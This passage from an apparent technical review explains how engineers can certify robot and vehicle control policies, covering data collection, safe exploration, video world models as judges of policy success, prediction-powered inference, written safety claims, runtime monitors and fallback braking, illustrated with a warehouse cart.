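They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. On the hovering task, repeated collection eventually worked with all three exploration distributions they tried, while training on a single distribution worked with only one of the three in each test. An earlier method that used expert data only in the first round stopped improving too soon.

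Each round of this method runs an unverified policy. A crash does no harm in a helicopter simulation, but it could on a real system. If the cart's first round had 100 steps, about 45 would be fast steps under the new policy, and the chance of at least one collision would be 60%. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or a random mixture of all of them. It covers the last policy only if successive policies settle into similar behavior, which Ross and Bagnell do not guarantee.

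### Exploring for every future policy

An organization that expects to certify many policies could instead collect data that cover all of them. In reward-free exploration, an agent gathers data before anyone specifies a task. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, temporarily reward the agent for reaching one particular state at one particular step, repeat this for every state and step, and then collect data with the resulting policies. For S states, A actions and runs of H steps, the coverage ratio of any policy is then at most 2SAH, except in states that every policy has at most a tiny probability of reaching.

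*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as an initial effort to gain coverage that benefits many tasks. The number of runs must grow at least as fast as S²AH²/ε², where ε is the permitted loss. This is S times the requirement for a single known reward. With 100 states (S), two actions (A), 20 steps (H) and an ε of 0.008, the formula gives about 10^11 runs before constant factors. The method would also reward a robot for reaching the staircase, so it suits a simulator or a protected test area better than a working warehouse.

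### Active learning for world models

Active learning uses a model's current weaknesses to choose its next training data. The simplest approach is to collect more data wherever predictions are worst. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) explains why this can fail. If an outcome is random, the error stays high however much data the model receives, so the collector keeps returning to the same place. One remedy, which the paper traces to work from 1991, is to reward the reduction in error instead of the error itself.

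Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, look for data that show what actions do. They prove that the influence of actions in the training data limits how much of that influence any model can explain. This limit is low for expert data, which helps explain the insensitivity to actions that Nam and colleagues found. Their method, AIM, rewards a robot for transitions whose outcome identifies the action and for visiting states that are rare in the data.

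In the simulated block-pushing task Push-T, Bateman and colleagues added 500 episodes collected with AIM to 3,000 expert episodes. When a weak policy controlled the robot, the model trained on this data predicted the position of the robot's tip as well as a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. Random exploration and several curiosity methods did not produce this improvement. Bateman and colleagues suggest that those methods create isolated "islands" of data, while AIM expands outward from familiar behavior. But when a policy pushed the block away from its goal, the model trained on 300,000 expert episodes predicted the block's position better, scoring 0.28 against 0.20 for the model trained with AIM data, where 1 is perfect.

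Rare accidents are difficult for such methods. If half of the cart's steps were fast, learning whether a step ended in a collision would provide only about 1% of the information needed to identify the step's speed. A collector that selects data by influence on the whole next state could therefore give collisions little weight, so the score above includes the effect on the certificate.

Another approach uses a network that estimates the world model's errors. In *ConfAL-WM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to a video model that had learned from one set of robot recordings and had to adapt to another, which covered 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. They trained the confidence network and an initial version of the video model on 6,248 episodes. They then selected 7,298 of 18,244 further episodes, taking more from tasks with low confidence and choosing at random within each task, and retrained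 the original video model on the selected episodes. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Training data | Image reconstruction (PSNR) | Scene consistency | Plausible interactions | Robot's path (nDTW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial 6,248 episodes | 0.645 | 0.905 | 0.554 | 0.144 |
| Random selection | 0.597 | 0.852 | 0.355 | 0.152 |
| Episodes with the largest actual error | 0.646 | 0.899 | 0.583 | 0.140 |
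| Selection by confidence | 0.675 | 0.920 | 0.592 | 0.165 |

Among the methods that only selected data, selection by confidence scored best on seven of nine measures. It even beat selection by actual error on most measures, perhaps because the worst episodes are not always the most useful. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the results for selection by confidence are averages of three training runs, while the result for actual error comes from one run and the figures for random selection match those of a single run. Random selection also scored below the initial model on several measures despite using more episodes, so differences between training runs may be large.

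The confidence network ranked whole tasks moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted risk and actual error. It was much less precise within an image, where the 5% of regions it rated riskiest overlapped little with the 5% that had the largest errors. The method also chose among existing recordings, so it could not supply data that all of them lacked. Liu, Wu and colleagues warn against replacing real-world validation with such models' predictions in safety-critical uses.

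### Letting a robot play

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected new data on a real robot arm. One AI model proposed tasks based on the scene, such as stacking or pushing an object, and another controlled the arm. Varying the instructions' wording changed the arm's behavior and produced missed grasps, slips and collisions as well as successes. The system could run for up to eight hours without supervision. The researchers gathered 30 hours of this robot play and compared it with six hours of human demonstrations and six hours of human play, in which operators handled the objects freely.

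The researchers tested the resulting video models on more than 500 clips from over 20 policies. For sliding objects, the perceptual error was 0.090 after training on demonstrations, 0.089 with human play and 0.077 with robot play, each with six hours of data. With 30 hours of robot play, it fell to 0.073. For collisions, the error was 0.086 with demonstrations and 0.074 with six hours of robot play, but the additional hours did not help until the researchers also changed the order of the training data.

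They then used the models to predict the success rates of 18 policies, running each policy 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in each model. With robot play, predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.88. Human play gave the worst predictions of policy performance and often blurry videos, although in the clip test it had improved on demonstrations for most kinds of failure. Yin and colleagues suggest that varied data can hurt if it does not resemble what policies do. For validation, this supports choosing data based on which states the target policy visits, not on novelty alone.

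Even with a correlation of 0.88, the predicted failure rates could be too low for every policy. The experiment also could not test a failure-rate limit such as 1%, because with 20 real trials, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 11 percentage points.

### When the necessary data are dangerous

PlayWorld's robot could safely make mistakes because it handled toys, blocks and towels within strict limits on its movements. In other settings, collecting the missing data could cause the accidents that the certificate is supposed to prevent. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving, an event no one could deliberately recreate with a person to collect data.

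Engineers can recreate some dangerous situations on a test track, using dummies for people and foam for shelves. If each fast step has a 2% risk of collision, 5,470 fast steps would cause about 109 collisions, which might be acceptable with foam. But dummies don't hesitate, change direction or misjudge the cart's speed as people do, so these tests don't cover human reactions.

Testers can also reduce the energy of a collision. At half speed, the cart has a quarter of the energy, but the test does not show whether the tires grip at full speed. A lighter cart at full speed preserves more of the relevant conditions, although its brakes stay cooler and it has no heavy load that could shift.

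Engineers can test components without causing collisions, by measuring braking on a rig and testing the camera on recorded images. Suppose a collision happens exactly when detection is late and braking is poor, and each has a probability of 1%. If the two are independent, the collision risk is 0.01%. If a wet floor causes glare and poor grip at the same time, the risk could be as high as 1%, and separate tests would not reveal the difference.

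Safe exploration starts from familiar behavior and expands it gradually. For the cart, engineers could raise the speed in small steps, proceeding only when a pessimistic model predicts an acceptable risk at the next speed. *ActSafe* (2024) proves that a method of this kind can remain safe while it learns if the dynamics follow a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes how smoothly outcomes vary. The paper extends the guarantee to other models whose uncertainty is well calibrated. An abrupt loss of grip at some speed could violate either assumption. Safe exploration also can't test states that the system can reach only by passing through unsafe ones.

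Some methods limit the average harm during collection instead. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) requires total safety performance to stay within a chosen fraction of what a trusted baseline policy would achieve. When the safety budget runs out, the method returns to the baseline until it has built up more. The paper proves that this constraint can prevent efficient testing if the unsafe action also has the most variable outcomes, as is the case with fast driving. If engineers allowed 10% more collisions than under the old controller, they could raise the share of fast steps only from 1% to about 1.15%, and would need about 26,000 steps to collect 300 fast ones. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) reports that a constrained data-collection policy can still give more precise estimates than running the target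 policy. This is an easier comparison than SaVeR's, which is with the best unconstrained method.

A backup controller can allow tests at full speed by braking when a separate sensor detects an obstacle. Engineers can't observe what would have happened without an intervention, so they should count every intervention as a collision if they want to certify the policy alone. If the backup will remain in use, they can certify the combination. For example, if they have established that the risk on fast steps without the backup is at most 2%, the backup can be allowed to fail in at most 2.7% of emergencies. About 108 successful staged emergencies would support that limit at 95% confidence, far fewer than the 5,470 fast steps otherwise needed. But the staged emergencies have to resemble real ones, in which a dirty lens or a wet floor could make the policy and the backup fail together.

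### Freezing the policy and testing again

Engineers usually refit the model and optimize the policy again after collecting new data, which changes what they have to test. If fast driving causes collisions in the tests, the new model will predict a high collision risk for fast driving, and the optimizer will stop choosing it. The new policy may instead save time by cutting corners at low speed, passing within centimeters of the shelves. Neither the old log nor the fast-driving tests would cover that behavior.

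Engineers therefore need to freeze the policy, including the software that processes its sensor data, before its final test. They then simulate the frozen policy, recompute the scores and set the sample size. The final test needs its own data, so if half of each new batch goes to training, the cart needs about 10,940 fast steps.

If the policy fails, engineers can use the test data in the next round of training, but the next policy needs a fresh test. Some earlier results may still apply. For example, engineers can reuse an upper limit on the risk of driving fast if it came from separate test data and the new policy drives fast under the same conditions, rather than in narrower aisles.

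Repeated tests also have to share a total error budget, as in Dejavu, so each test must be longer. If the first test receives half of a 5% budget, it needs about 6,740 collision-free fast steps instead of 5,470. Engineers can avoid some of these rounds by restricting the optimizer to behavior they have already tested, but this gives up possible improvements elsewhere.

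## Real trials, stated limits and monitoring

After engineers have frozen a policy and tested its riskiest actions, they can run it in the real environment. Real trials are slow and sometimes dangerous, so engineers will run few of them, while a world model can produce thousands of simulated runs overnight. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses the real trials to measure the simulation's error and then corrects the simulated result.

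### Correcting many simulations with a few trials

Let Y be the outcome of a real run, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let f be the outcome when engineers simulate the same policy from a matching starting situation. Whatever the quality of the simulation,

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f].

Engineers can estimate the first term from N simulated runs and the second from n matched pairs of real and simulated runs:

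estimated success rate = (1/N) · Σ_j f_j + (1/n) · Σ_i (Y_i − f_i).

The doubly robust estimator also adds a measured correction to a prediction. Here the real outcomes come from running the new policy, so the correction needs no importance weights. The estimate is unbiased if both averages use starting situations drawn at random from the same distribution.

Suppose a robot arm attempts to pick up 50 objects, and engineers simulate the same 50 attempts.

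| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real success | 30 | 2 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

The real success rate is 64% and the simulated one is 76%, so the average difference is −12 percentage points. If the arm succeeds in 80% of 1,000 further simulated attempts, the corrected estimate is 80% minus 12 percentage points, or 68%.

Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n,

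compared with Var(Y)/n for the real trials alone. In the example, the standard error falls from 6.8 to 6.2 percentage points, so the 50 real trials are worth about 60. More simulation shrinks only the first term, which is already small. The second term depends on how well the simulation predicts individual outcomes. If f and Y vary equally, their correlation must exceed 0.5 for the simulations to help at all (in the example it is 0.55).

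Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the method on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 matched trials at a time and computed confidence intervals that are valid for any sample size. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects, counting its average score for one object over five starting positions as one trial. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 and reduced the number of real trials needed for that precision by over 25%. For a general-purpose policy fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When they restricted that policy to three easier starting positions,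 the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not help.

The savings are modest and come from a conventional physics simulator, not a learned world model. The guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiment, the simulated objects came from a separate library, which Badithela and colleagues filtered for categories and shapes similar to those of the real objects.

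### What a few trials can show about the cart

The cart's new policy collides in about 30% of real runs, so ten real runs would be enough for a 97% chance of seeing at least one collision. Fifty real runs would produce about 15 collisions, while the matching simulations would produce almost none, and the corrected estimate would be close to the true 30%.

However, the simulated runs would add no precision, even if the model were perfect. Every run of the cart starts in much the same way, and chance decides which ones end in a collision, so no simulation could predict the outcomes of individual runs. A low correlation between matched outcomes therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is bad. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same random seed in both settings and averaging 20 simulations from slightly different starting positions.

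Rare failures are harder to measure. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in a collision, engineers need 299 real runs without one. Simulations that also show almost no collisions cannot reduce this number. Suppose the engineers start from the model's predicted collision rate of 0.2% and use the real runs only to limit the collisions it misses. They then need 373 collision-free runs, because they must show that missed collisions occur in fewer than 0.8% of runs.

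### Learned video models as judges of robot policies

Several groups have tried to replace most real trials with simulated runs in video world models. A person or another AI model watches the generated video and decides whether the robot succeeded. Three studies from October 2026 compared success rates obtained this way with reference results.

| World model | Policies | Reference | Correlation |
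| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProWorld | 3, each on 4 tasks | 200 real runs | 0.95 |
| HF-WM | 6, each in 90 sessions | 540 real runs | 0.983 |
| DreamTrue | 4, each on 3 tasks at 2 difficulty levels | 240 runs in a physics simulator | 0.937 (rank correlation) |

The first study, *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), let each policy react to the generated images and to a predicted state of the robot. Two other world models did much worse on the same comparison, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.67, but ProWorld had the advantage of being fine-tuned on recordings from the same robot and tasks.

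HF-WM, from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has the highest correlation, but its test was easier in one respect. The model received the sequence of actions each policy had taken in the real run, and those actions can reveal what happened. For example, a robot that misses an object may go back and try again. A policy that has never run on a real robot has no such record of actions.

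DreamTrue also received action sequences from the policies. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 7.08 percentage points in the success rate, compared with 12.92 for a baseline model. Each combination of policy, task and difficulty had ten runs, so this error amounts to less than one wrong outcome per ten runs, after mistakes in opposite directions cancel. It is still about nine times the cart's allowance of 0.8 points, and it was measured against a simulator.

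### Failed actions that appear to succeed

All of these groups describe the same fault. In the generated video, a gripper closes beside an object, but the object still rises with it. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, in which the object nearly always rises after the gripper closes. A model can learn this pattern without learning that the lift depends on contact, much as the cart's model fails to learn that collisions depend on speed.

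Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the largest body of evidence in *GigaWorld-1*. They collected 324,000 segments of simulated robot runs from a public competition, with 20 to 30 segments chained together to make each complete run. People scored each run on whether it reached the same outcome as the real robot and whether it looked right. In tests on four tasks, the competition models they compared often overestimated the policies' success. The group's own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real rates, but Ma and colleagues still list overly optimistic predictions about failed contact as a problem to solve.

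The remedies all expose the model to failure. Wang and colleagues replayed successful simulated runs with the arm slightly displaced, so that the gripper missed, and added the results to the training data. Li and colleagues altered recorded actions, generated videos of the consequences and trained a second model on human judgments to penalize impossible events. In 160 test cases with altered actions, the share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48% to 6%. Tu and colleagues used a similar method. Their model followed the robot's actions about equally well in failed and successful runs, while other models were less accurate in failed runs.

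Correlation is a poor measure of this fault. Before Wang and colleagues added the failure data, the line relating the real success rate x to the predicted rate was 0.76x + 18.4, in percent, so a policy that always failed would have received a predicted success rate of about 18%. Afterward, the line was 0.82x + 10.5, and the same policy would receive about 11%. Despite this substantial improvement, the correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95.

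### Why a high correlation does not cover a new policy

Suppose a world model scores six existing policies, and its predictions are close.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 24% |
| B | 35% | 37% |
| C | 50% | 53% |
| D | 65% | 66% |
| E | 80% | 79% |
| F | 90% | 91% |

The correlation across the first six policies is above 0.99. Engineers then optimize a seventh policy in the model. The model predicts 98% success, but the policy exploits an error in the model and succeeds only 60% of the time in reality. The engineers could not detect this from the first six results. Even if they tested the seventh policy and included it, the correlation would still be 0.87, about the same as PlayWorld's 0.88.

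The published comparisons used existing policies, not policies optimized in the world model that scored them, so they did not test for model exploitation, the main concern when an optimizer has produced the policy. They also included few policies. If the six in Tu and colleagues' study were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.85 to 0.998. A newly optimized policy is not part of any such sample, so even a narrow interval would not apply to it.

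These models can still help engineers discard weak policies or choose which to test first, but to approve a policy, engineers need real trials of that policy. A correction measured on an older policy has the same limitation as the correlation, because the new policy may encounter different errors.

### A ladder of evidence for world models

Oefinger and colleagues propose a standard for deciding when a generative world model's evaluation of a policy should count as safety evidence. They adapted it from methods for accrediting conventional simulators and from safety standards for road vehicles. Each level of the standard also requires the evidence of the levels below it.

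| Level | What the developers must show |
| --- | --- |
| L0: generation quality | The videos look plausible and stay coherent |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos |
| L2: envelope-declared | Within stated conditions and a stated time horizon, responses match reality; the system detects and refuses inputs outside them |
| L3: failure-attributable | Engineers can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's |
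| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, success in simulation predicts success in reality |

A verdict is admissible only at L2 or higher, and only within the stated conditions.

To try out the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), on 400 clips. They commanded one of eight maneuvers, such as a left curve, and used a separate network to infer from the generated video what the car had done.

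| Measure | Vista | Epona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from real video (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Share of commanded maneuvers carried out | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time until the average path error exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista has better video scores than Epona but follows commands less well, so choosing a test simulator by how realistic its videos look would select the wrong one. One pair of models cannot show how often this happens. The comparison was also not fully symmetric, because the Vista videos came from an earlier benchmark while the researchers generated Epona's themselves.

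Ma and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Their measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with the human scores, but those scores included visual quality, so some of the correlation was built in. Measures of background stability correlated negatively with the scores, because a video in which nothing moves does well on those measures. In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of video models, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a wider shift in evaluation from visual fidelity toward interaction and the decisions that depend on it.

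Both driving models pass L1, because it only requires them to follow commands significantly more often than chance, which is one in eight. Vista passes although it carries out the wrong maneuver two thirds of the time. For L2, Oefinger and colleagues measured only the time horizon, and compared the generated path with the commanded one instead of with real driving. They did not test whether the models' responses match real physics or whether a system could refuse unfamiliar inputs. L3 and L4 remain untested, and it is still unknown whether the levels are in the right order and sufficient together.

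The robot studies provide the kind of correlations L4 requires, but L4 also depends on the stated conditions and refusals of L2 and the failure analysis of L3. For a certificate, engineers would need a limit on the error in the violation rate as well as L4's correlation.

### Writing the claim

This work should produce a claim that someone else can check and that engineers can withdraw when it no longer applies. Suppose the cart's engineers fit better brakes, train and freeze a revised policy, and complete 299 real runs without a collision. Their claim might read as follows.

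| Part of the claim | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Policy version | Controller 4.2, including its camera software and brake settings |
| Operating limits | Dry, level floors; aisles at least 2 meters wide; loads up to 50 kg |
| Horizon | One run of up to 20 steps |
| Result and confidence | Fewer than 1% of runs end in a collision, at 95% confidence |
| Evidence | 299 real runs without a collision, on jobs drawn at random from the warehouse's schedule |
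| Assumptions | Runs are independent; people behave as they did during the trials; engineers maintain the brakes |
| Withdrawal | Any change to the controller; a longer stopping distance than in the trials; an alarm from the collision monitor |

If the number comes from a world model, the claim should also identify the model's version, the data behind it and the set of models over which the verifier took the worst case. Readers can then see which part of the result rests on observation.

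The horizon matters because people will apply the claim to longer periods than the trials covered. A cart that makes 50 runs a day, each with a 1% risk of collision, has a 39% chance of at least one collision on any given day. An operator who cares about collisions per month needs a much lower limit on the risk per run.

The result also holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. If 30 of the 299 runs had taken place on wet floors, those 30 runs would support an upper limit of only about 9.5% on the wet-floor collision rate. The engineers could exclude wet floors from the claim or test them separately, but they should not apply the average to both wet and dry floors.

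Designers of a conventional system can choose its operating limits in advance. Oefinger and colleagues point out that for a learned world model, the training data determine where the model works, so engineers have to estimate those limits statistically. Some limits, such as a maximum load, are still easy to state and measure, but limits such as "scenes similar to the training data" depend on out-of-distribution detectors, which can miss the cases that matter.

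### Checks while the policy runs

During operation, a monitor can check whether the cart is still within its stated limits, for example by measuring its load and the moisture on the floor. It can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. If the model predicts the cart will stop within 1.5 meters and the cart repeatedly takes 2, an assumption has failed. This comparison can catch errors that an ensemble misses, such as those in Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor test, but it warns only after the unexpected event has begun.

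A safety filter tries to act earlier, using a model to predict before each action whether the system could still avoid a failure afterward. If so, it lets the action through. Otherwise, it substitutes a fallback such as braking. The uncertainty-aware latent safety filters of Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy make this prediction in a world model's compressed internal state. They also treat entering an unfamiliar situation as a failure, so the filter steers the system away from situations where the model's predictions cannot be trusted.

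This only works if the filter detects the danger or the unfamiliarity. A filter based on the cart's original model, or on an ensemble of similar models, would never block fast driving, but one with a separate rule based on counts, such as requiring several thousand safe examples of a maneuver, would.

False alarms also matter, because frequent ones may lead operators to loosen the threshold or learn to ignore the alarm. Seo and colleagues' best monitor wrongly flagged 7% of safe states. If a cart's monitor had that false-alarm rate at every step, independently, it would interrupt 77% of 20-step runs. A filter also changes where the system goes, so if the claim is meant to cover the system with its filter, engineers have to run the final trials with the filter on.

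### Staged release and tests that continue

A staged release limits the harm if the claim is wrong. The cart might first run among foam obstacles, then at night with a supervisor who can stop it, then in one aisle during the day, and only later throughout the warehouse. If the cart's original policy had passed every earlier check, a single cart making 50 runs a day would have about 15 collisions on its first day, and a fleet of 20 would have about 300. Each stage needs to last long enough for people to get used to the carts, because some risks appear only after people adapt.

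Operators will want to look at the results after every run. The betting test that Dejavu uses to approve policies allows this, and operators can turn it around to detect an unsafe one. Let Z_n be 1 if run n ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and updates it after each run:

K_n = K_{n−1} · ( 1 + λ · (Z_n − 0.01) ).

If the collision risk never exceeds 1% per run, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the operators check it. With a stake λ of 10, each collision multiplies the capital by 10.9 and each safe run by 0.9, so two collisions within the first 18 runs push it past 20 and trigger the alarm. At the original policy's 30% collision rate, the second collision would come after about seven runs on average.

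Small violations take far longer to detect. In the earlier example of people who start walking in front of a cart because it always brakes, the collision rate rises from 0.8% to 1.6% of runs. Even with the best stake for that rate, about 0.6, detection would take around 1,950 runs and 31 collisions. No single stake suits both large and small violations, but the monitor can split its starting capital between a high stake and a low one.

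Operators can detect the change sooner by also watching the events that lead to collisions. Suppose people stepped in front of the cart in 10% of runs during the trials and now do so in 20%. A betting test on this share would typically detect the increase after about 70 runs, possibly before any collision. The warning shows that an assumption in the claim has failed, which is enough reason to suspend the claim, although the test does not measure the new collision rate.

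Long periods of safe operation also make the monitor slow to react if the brakes later fail, because the capital falls during safe runs. With a stake of 10, it falls to about 0.00003 after 100 safe runs. Operators can restart the test at regular intervals and give each restart a share of the total false-alarm budget.

When a monitor raises an alarm, the simplest response is to return to the previous policy. That policy's record may no longer apply if people have changed their behavior in the meantime, so operators need to check that the record still holds before they rely on it.

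### When the alarm comes too late

A fallback needs time and space to work. A cart moving at 3 meters per second that can brake at 3 meters per second squared needs 1.5 meters to stop. If the alarm and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the cart travels another 0.9 meters first, for a total of 2.4 meters. If the monitor detects a person only 2 meters away, the cart will hit them at about 1.5 meters per second, after braking has removed almost three quarters of its kinetic energy.

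Engineers should count such events as violations even though the monitor worked as designed. A better detector might give more warning. Otherwise, engineers have to keep the policy out of situations from which the fallback cannot recover. On a dry floor, with a detection range of 2 meters, the cart could stop in time from 2.6 meters per second, so a hard speed limit at that value would make the fallback effective again.

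Filters that rely on learned predictions also need those predictions to remain accurate until the system is safe. A car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour and braking at 7 meters per second squared takes about 4 seconds to stop. The average path error exceeded half a lane after 3.2 seconds in Epona's videos and after 1.6 seconds in Vista's, so a filter built on either model could not reliably predict the end of an emergency stop.

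Some systems have no safe fallback. An aircraft cannot stop in midair, stopping a drug abruptly can harm a patient, and a software agent may already have deleted the only copy of a file. In these cases, an alarm can limit further damage and lead engineers to withdraw the claim, but it cannot prevent the first failure. Engineers then need either to have the evidence before the policy takes the action or to remove the action from the policy.
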